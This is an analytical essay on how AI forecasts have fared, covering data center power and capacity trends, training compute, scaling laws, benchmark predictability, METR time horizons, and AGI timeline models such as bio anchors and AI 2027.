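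The equipment count measured the present accurately, but the assumption that efficiency would keep pace with demand proved wrong. Earlier extrapolations had failed by assuming the opposite. Forecasters should have trusted the engineers' optimism about efficiency in 2010 and the growth in demand in 2018, but it is hard to see how anyone could have known in advance when to switch from one assumption to the other.

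The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and that their use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017. Counting backward at that rate gives 210 terawatt-hours for 2018, almost the same as Masanet and colleagues' figure. The agency's main scenario reaches 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is below even Andrae and Edler's low scenario, despite an AI boom they hadn't foreseen.

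If the agency is right, the central forecast from 2015 will turn out about three times too high, with nearly all of the error coming from the 2010s. The forecast started from about 200 terawatt-hours in 2010 and implied average growth of roughly 14.5% a year, which would triple consumption in eight years. Instead, consumption stayed nearly flat for eight years. The agency expects growth of about 15% a year from 2024 to 2030, so the old growth rate may be about right for the current decade.

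Current forecasts of data center electricity use give wide ranges to reflect their uncertainty. Lawrence Berkeley projects 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2028, and the International Energy Agency's scenarios for the world in 2035 run from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

### A list checked against chip sales

In an earlier study, from April 2025, Pilz and colleagues also combined a list with a top-down estimate. They listed about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025, drawing mostly on company announcements, existing rankings and records of large training runs. They then compared the total capacity with estimates of AI chip production and sales, and found that the list contained only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

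A list with such low coverage can still show how fast the largest systems are growing, provided it doesn't miss many of them, but it can't be used to measure the world total. Pilz and colleagues' dataset included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. They fitted their trend to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

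Growth soon outpaced this trend. In March 2025 the leading system, Colossus, had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. Doubling every nine months would have taken the record to about 1.0 million by the end of November 2026, but Epoch AI now lists 1.475 million at Colossus 2. One reason may be that the data behind the trend included government and university machines. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while those owned by companies grew 2.7-fold. Even the company rate would have given only 1.1 million, so growth must also have accelerated.

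Their forecast for June 2030, which can't yet be checked, is that the largest system will use 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, with hardware costing $200 billion. They expected power to be the main obstacle, and the projects known so far fall well short of 9 gigawatts. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028.

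### How large will the largest site be in October 2027?

In June 2026, Epoch AI's trend and its project list implied very different capacities for the largest site in October 2027. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents on July 1, 2026. If the largest site's capacity doubled every seven months, following the trend, it would reach 1.1 × 2^(15/7), or about 4.9 million, by October 1, 2027. But the largest site on Epoch's list for that date was Goodnight, with 2.0 million. Epoch expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

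Part of the gap comes from starting at Colossus 2, which was about 25% above the trend line when it set its record. New records are often above the line because a single large building opens all at once. The line itself reached only 3.9 million in early October 2027, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 5.5 million. The project list was still well below that interval.

The date matters too. Epoch AI's list had two much larger sites opening shortly afterward:

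| Date | Trend line (90% interval) | Largest site on the June list |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2027 | 3.9 million (2.7–5.5) | 2.0 million, Goodnight |
| November 15, 2027 | 4.5 million (3.1–6.4) | 3.5 million, QTS Cedar Rapids |
| January 1, 2028 | 5.2 million (3.6–7.6) | 3.7 million, Meta Hyperion |

In three months, the ratio of the trend line's figure to the list's falls from about 2 to 1.4. At the usual pace of growth, a 1.4-fold gap is equivalent to a delay of three to four months. Much of the disagreement about October is therefore about whether a few very large buildings open before or after that month.

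The first part of this forecast can already be checked. The June trend line put the largest site at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026, while no site on the June list was due to exceed 1.1 million. According to Epoch AI, the largest site reached 1.475 million, so the trend line was about 5% too low and the list about 25% too low.

The list was too low because it left out later growth at Colossus 2, a campus it already included, not because it missed a hidden site. By August, Epoch AI had added an expansion of the campus to 1.82 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, and part of that expansion was apparently running by November.

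Extrapolating the trend from the newest record gives 1.475 × 2^(10/7), or about 4.0 million, for October 2027. Colossus 2 should have 1.82 million by then, and Goodnight 2.0 million if it keeps its June date. The gap between the trend and the largest project has narrowed from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 2. Uncertainty about the growth rate can't explain the remaining gap, since even the slow end of Epoch's simulations, 2.3-fold a year, gives a record of 3.0 million. A record of only 2.0 million would mean that the doubling time had lengthened from seven months to almost two years.

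### Could an undisclosed site fill the gap?

Project lists show less computing capacity worldwide than chip-sales estimates do, almost entirely because the lists are missing sites. At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered only 26% of the world total.

A thousand data centers missing from project lists, with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, would add 10 million to the world total without changing the record for the largest site. To put that record back on trend, a single campus would need about 4 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's present efficiency, this would take 3.4 gigawatts of IT power and cost nearly $130 billion. With chips twice as efficient, it would still take 1.7 gigawatts, more than any site has today.

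Such a campus would be very hard to keep off the list, because Epoch AI has put most of its effort into finding the largest sites. However, it acknowledges that at least one past record is probably missing and that it could have overlooked a large facility outside the United States. The sites it has found in China so far are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

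A surprise is also unlikely because any new site that could set the record in October 2027 is almost certainly under construction already, with cleared land and large buildings visible from above. In June 2026, a company could still have started a new campus and finished it by October 2027, since Colossus 2 took only about 15 and a half months to reach 1 gigawatt. By December, only ten months were left, and the sites Epoch had followed by late 2025 all needed at least a year.

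An unannounced expansion of a known site is more likely, as events in autumn 2026 showed, but it would have to be very large. To go from 1.82 million to 4.0 million, Colossus 2 would need about 1.8 gigawatts more IT power between late February and October 2027. Its current plan adds 585 megawatts in about eight months. The owner would have to build more than three times as fast as planned, or about twice as fast with much more efficient chips.

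So undisclosed sites probably account for very little of the gap in October 2027, and unlisted expansions account for perhaps a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Most of the rest depends on Cedar Rapids, whose 3.5 million H100-equivalents would nearly close the gap if they arrived six weeks early. But the site's first phase is already late. A record of 2 to 2.5 million in October 2027 looks much more likely than 4 million.

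That still wouldn't prove that growth had slowed permanently, because a project list nearly always shows a slowdown in its later years. Companies haven't yet started, or even announced, many of the sites that will open then. The same doubt applies to the power data. Of the five future records that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, the two due by early 2027 were roughly on trend, while the three due in 2028 had about half the power that the trend predicted. A bent line fitted the past and projected records better than a straight one, and after the bend power doubled only every 20 months. Epoch called this weak evidence at most, since it rests on six past records and five plans.

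Computing capacity seems to recover in late 2027 while power doesn't, because the planned sites are supposed to have much better chips. Meta's Hyperion is projected to have about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, based on 3.7 million H100-equivalents in the June projections and 1,676 megawatts in the September ones. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 per megawatt. Hyperion's figure would be an improvement of nearly 90% in 13 months, compared with a usual rate of about 40% a year. If the new chips are late or less efficient than planned, the record will fall further behind the trend even if every building opens on time.

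April 2028 will be a better test than October 2027 because both Cedar Rapids and Hyperion should be running by then. The June trend gives 7.0 million H100-equivalents for the start of that month, with a 90% interval whose lower bound is 4.7 million. The largest site on the June list still had 3.7 million.

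## Do computing power and past scores predict what models can do?

Forecasters can't predict what the best AI model will be able to do from the size of the world's largest data center alone, even if they forecast that size perfectly. They also need to know how much of its capacity the owner will use to train one model, and how much a model improves with more training. Both are hard to predict, so many forecasters ignore hardware and extend the trend in past test scores instead.

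### From a cluster to a training run

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

Training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. If it is 30%, 100,000 H100s can perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, would need about two weeks to perform 10²⁷ operations. These are upper limits on the computing available to one job, because a developer may use only some of the chips or divide the site among many smaller jobs.

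Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to need roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. GPT-5 instead likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

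Developers train models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to make post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a model could then reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result.

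OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could manage while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Experiments also use chips that could otherwise go to training runs. Epoch AI cites media reports indicating that experiments took up most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024.

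The trend in training compute would have misled forecasters in the same way. The compute used to train the very largest models grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet Epoch AI found that most of the best-performing models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A forecaster who correctly predicted the size of the largest training run could have overestimated the compute used for the best model by more than a factor of ten.

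Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, so at that rate it would match a pretraining budget 100 times larger in about eight months. After that, more post-training would mean a much larger run overall. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check this, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute anymore.

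### What a scaling law predicts

As long as the training method stays the same, compute is a good guide to a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A scaling law is a formula for this relationship. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. Training compute is approximately 6 × *N* × *D*.

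Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give a loss of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers the loss to about 1.86. This means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. The prediction is precise, but nobody can tell from it whether the larger model will be able to fix a software bug that the smaller one couldn't.

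### Why test scores are harder to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find the point at which predictability disappears. For each question, they measured the correlation between a family's results and training compute after each step in calculating the test score. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match. The table shows the results for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

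| Step | What it measures | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write | about 90% |
| Probability | the same without the logarithm | about 90% |
| Share of listed answers | that probability divided by the total for all the listed answers | about 40% |
| Brier score | squared distance from a perfect set of probabilities | about 40% |
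| Accuracy | 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability, otherwise 0 | fewer still |

Most of the loss in predictability happens at the third step, where the wrong answers enter the calculation. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the three wrong answers 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The correct answer has half of the four answers' total probability, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives 4% to the correct answer, 6% to one wrong answer and 1% to each of the other two. The correct answer's log-likelihood has improved, as expected from a scaling law, but its share of the total has fallen to a third, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

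Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tend to rise together as compute increases, but only loosely. Among cases where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes accuracy only if one of them was close to becoming more probable than the correct answer.

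Predicting accuracy properly would therefore require a separate trend for every wrong answer to every question. The researchers think this may be possible, but they didn't try it. Their largest model also had only 13 billion parameters. And their explanation applies to multiple-choice tests, not to tasks like writing a program, where the model doesn't choose from a list. Long tasks have a different problem because many steps must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, that rises to 54%.

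Compute can still predict scores fairly well when everything else stays the same. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, so their training methods were probably similar. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used these models to estimate how much benchmark scores improve with pretraining compute, then predicted how GPT-4.5 should compare with GPT-4, which had used a tenth as much compute as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. GPT-5 then surpassed it on many tasks with less compute, which a forecast based on compute alone would have missed.

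### Testing forecasts on old models

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), one of the first systematic backtests, David Owen predicted the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones, across a tenfold increase in compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks. A forecaster can therefore predict an overall score reasonably well and still have little idea which tasks a model will be able to do.

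*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores on 38 models. Two predict a score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, or PC-1, the single number that best summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks.

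The researchers split the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models that set a new record. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
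|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used release date rather than compute. Release date probably works well for the leading models because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. It would work badly for small models, which developers keep releasing long after better ones exist. The two-step methods do better only with the right starting input, since going from compute through Elo gave the worst result. The differences between methods come from a small number of models. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest shows little about forecasts a year or more ahead.

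Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line. They used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They chose Elo because ratings were available for nearly all leading models. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best publicly known one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with their simple agent and 62% with the best one.

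| Benchmark | January 2026, simple agent | January 2026, best agent | Date for a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, the human expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

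For SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for the best agents was slightly too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for January 2026. The forecast for simple agents was much too low. A minimal agent from the benchmark's developers scored about 74% with the same model, 20 points above the forecast. That agent wasn't identical to the one in the forecast, but most of the gap probably comes from the models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too conservative because it relied mainly on models from before the improvements in post-training.

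On RE-Bench, models also seem to have improved faster than forecast. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed four of the benchmark's tasks in 86% to 100% of attempts, while Opus 4.5 had passed them in 0% to 50%. These results come from the evaluator METR, which marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. The forecast was for an average score, so the results and the forecast aren't directly comparable.

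### How METR measures a time horizon

Instead of predicting scores on a fixed test, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model usually fails. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks to establish how long they take a person. METR then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

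Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. To get a trend, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against their release dates.

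The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours, but the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The human times are for people new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less than 12 hours.

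In January 2026, METR (2026) published a new version of its estimates with more tasks. The doubling time depends on both the tasks and the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

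METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old results in both columns. In the other rows, estimated growth became faster mostly because METR changed its tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed.

The new set has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In the January table, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. One of the original study's main authors wrote that month, in a note for METR (2026), that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

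### How much depends on the curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is a meaningful change to a single model's estimate, but it barely affects the trend, because a 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of growth at the fastest rate in the January table.

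METR then tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the same results, and most of them lowered the horizons of recent models. Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed very easy tasks. Surprisingly, when METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve is steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

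A few tasks can also make a large difference. Without the publicly available tasks, which a developer could in theory have used for training, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, to about seven hours. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. Nearly all the fall comes from the RE-Bench tasks, which involve making a program run faster or a model perform better, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 may simply be very good at this sort of work.

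The human times are also uncertain. METR calculated that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates in any such collection are likely to be too high, and correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25% to 40%. But METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

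### Running out of long tasks

The curve is least reliable at the top of the scale, where forecasters need it most. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. None of the tasks in the January set takes a person more than 30 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. It also reports that METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added this model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had already called the task set nearly saturated in its progress report for February (METR (2026)).

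A forecaster who treated "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 could have mistaken the limit of the test for a slowdown. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 110 days.

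This result allows a rough check of the January doubling times. OpenAI released Astra a little over nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days would have given about 15 hours by then, 131 days about 24 hours, and 89 days about 48 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so the fastest trend came closest, even though it used the fewest years of data. The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed its tasks again and "about a work week" is imprecise.

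### A steadier index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its original method estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values whose differences best explained the scores. Old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones can share the scale as long as some models have taken both, so the series can continue after models master an individual benchmark. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better estimates of uncertainty.

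The best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. This linear rise is compatible with the exponential growth in METR's time horizon, because the index works much like a logarithm. If both measure the same progress, each doubling of the time horizon, which takes 3.6 months, corresponds to about 4 to 4.5 points on the index.

The index is steady partly because it averages scores, which can hide differences that matter to a forecast. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A forecaster interested in programming who relied on the overall ranking would have picked the wrong model.

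Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the newest score, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Fable 5.2 scored eight points more than Astra after only about two months, a gain that would take more than six months at the usual pace. One record is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

### Little warning from a score near zero

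Many forecasts assume that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, as Pimpale and colleagues did. On such a curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of solving a problem by the same factor each year. If that factor is ten and the score starts at 0.5%, it rises to about 5%, 33%, 83% and 98% over the next four years. The score seems to stand still and then jump, even though the underlying ability improves at a steady rate.

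The early part of this curve is also almost impossible to measure. On a test with 50 problems, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of solving none, and a model with a rate of 0.05% has a 98% chance. A forecaster who sees a score of zero can't tell these models apart, although one is a year ahead of the other.

Success rates on single tasks can change even faster. In METR's January set, one RE-Bench task asks the model to improve a small chatbot through reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 never succeeded at it, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, succeeded every time. On another task, finding a formula that fits some data, the success rate went from 0% to 83%. METR usually runs each task about eight times, and it is quite possible for a model that succeeds 20% of the time to fail all eight, so there may have been some ability that the earlier scores of zero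 didn't show.

Forecasters can also be surprised when they have years of data. One group of researchers measured how long a problem models can solve without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their paper *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They couldn't narrow the range because Astra solved nearly every problem in their test, but even the low end was above their median forecast for 2028.

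### Is progress speeding up?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying the company's internal data. In its November 5 report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up. METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this figure very uncertain.

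If METR is right, a forecast based on computing power would have missed most of the change. Outsiders might have missed it even with good test scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that results from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos was released, followed by progress at the old rate. The continued acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

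Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster by comparison. The benchmark index behind the estimate covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a broader version of this last objection, arguing that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. It cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly in these data from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and the mix of tasks that employees give to models may have changed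 during that time. But they come from actual work, unlike METR's main series.

METR's newest tasks give the objection some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Extending METR's trend may therefore be a reasonable way to forecast when models will pass longer programming tasks. Forecasters don't yet have a comparable series for judgment, and they can't extend a trend from scores that are all zero.

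## How have forecasts of major AI milestones held up?

Benchmark forecasts are usually for a year or two ahead. The best-known AI forecasts give dates for much larger events, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Most of those dates are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But people can check the inputs behind the dates and the same forecasters' smaller predictions for the years in between.

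### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy compared the computing needed to train an AGI with the computing that a developer could afford. For the first amount she made several guesses from biology, including one from the capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. The second amount would grow with spending, with cheaper chips, and with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing. Forecasters call computing adjusted for better methods effective compute. If it grows at a constant rate, the step to a date is short:

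Years until AGI = log(effective compute needed ÷ effective compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's central date was in the 2050s. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the date from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Most of his findings apply to Cotra's inputs too, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

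| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, even though their forecasts mostly predate the data center boom. Their big mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. If AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, roughly the gap in Cotra's model, developers would need about 22 years to close it at the forecast growth of 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 at the corrected rate of 10.7-fold. Correcting algorithmic progress alone gives 13 years. A hundredfold mistake in the amount of computing needed shifts the date by less than four years, so the growth rate mattered more than the stranger biological guesses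 that critics had paid a lot of attention to, one of which counted the computing done by all animal brains throughout evolution.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a paper about image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 model halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She expected slower progress toward AGI than on a narrow benchmark, so she assumed only about 30%. This moved her estimate further from the 200% in Epoch AI's data, though even 68% would have been far too low. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

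With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. That doesn't prove the method works, because nobody has been able to check how much computing an AGI needs. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date that early. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra's model used single values for important growth rates, which made its range of dates too narrow.

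### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They supported it with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would exist, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of the model's two versions used these inputs:

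- the 80% time horizon in early 2025, which the forecasters set at 15 minutes
- its doubling time, with a central value of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months
- the shape of the curve, with about a 40% chance of steady doubling and a 40% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last
- the horizon that a superhuman coder needs, which Lifland put at 10 years and the other main forecaster at 1.5 months
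- the amount by which AI speeds up AI research along the way

The model counts the doublings between the first horizon and the last, adds up the time they take, adds a few months for the coder to become cheap, and shortens the result to allow for faster research. If each doubling takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take:

Time = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

With 167 working hours in a month, the central values give these waiting times, before the last two adjustments:

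| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' requirements for a superhuman coder differed by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve this difference moves the forecast date by only about eight months.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a blogger and computational physicist, pointed out that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, even a nanosecond. titotal found little justification for choosing this curve, and fitted two others to METR's data that matched about equally well. By 2030, one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

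The model also fitted the past badly. Its formula for the speedup in research, when applied to past years, implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

The forecasters preferred a second version, which began with the date when AI would reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench. They had fitted a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the code never used it and instead used dates they had entered themselves. titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast hadn't come from the model.

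Lifland checked the critique before publication and accepted several of its points. He agreed that the graph wasn't representative, withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve, and revised the model to include uncertainty about how fast the doubling time shrinks. He still defended it as the least bad model available, and said that publishing a flawed model lets others criticize and improve it. titotal argued that a complicated model needs evidence for its extra parts, and that without that evidence, simulations can make guesses look more rigorous than they are.

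Of the inputs tested since, the doubling time did well, at least at first. By early 2026, METR's 80% horizon had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. The RE-Bench dates did worse. One forecaster thought a score of 1.5 would most likely come in the second half of 2025, but the best known score at the end of that year was 1.13. Nobody can test the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreement about the curve's shape could lead to vastly different predictions. They now preferred a different input, which largely concedes titotal's point about the model's structure.

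### What does 65% of the pace mean?

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 100% means that a quantity moved as far as it did in the scenario over the same period. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value by October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace. But its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

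A single percentage hides this spread and depends on how the graders average. The AI Futures Project first averaged within categories such as computing and revenue, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing, where the scenario did well. It was sensible to avoid giving computing so much weight, but the choice of method determines whether the forecast looks fairly good or very good.

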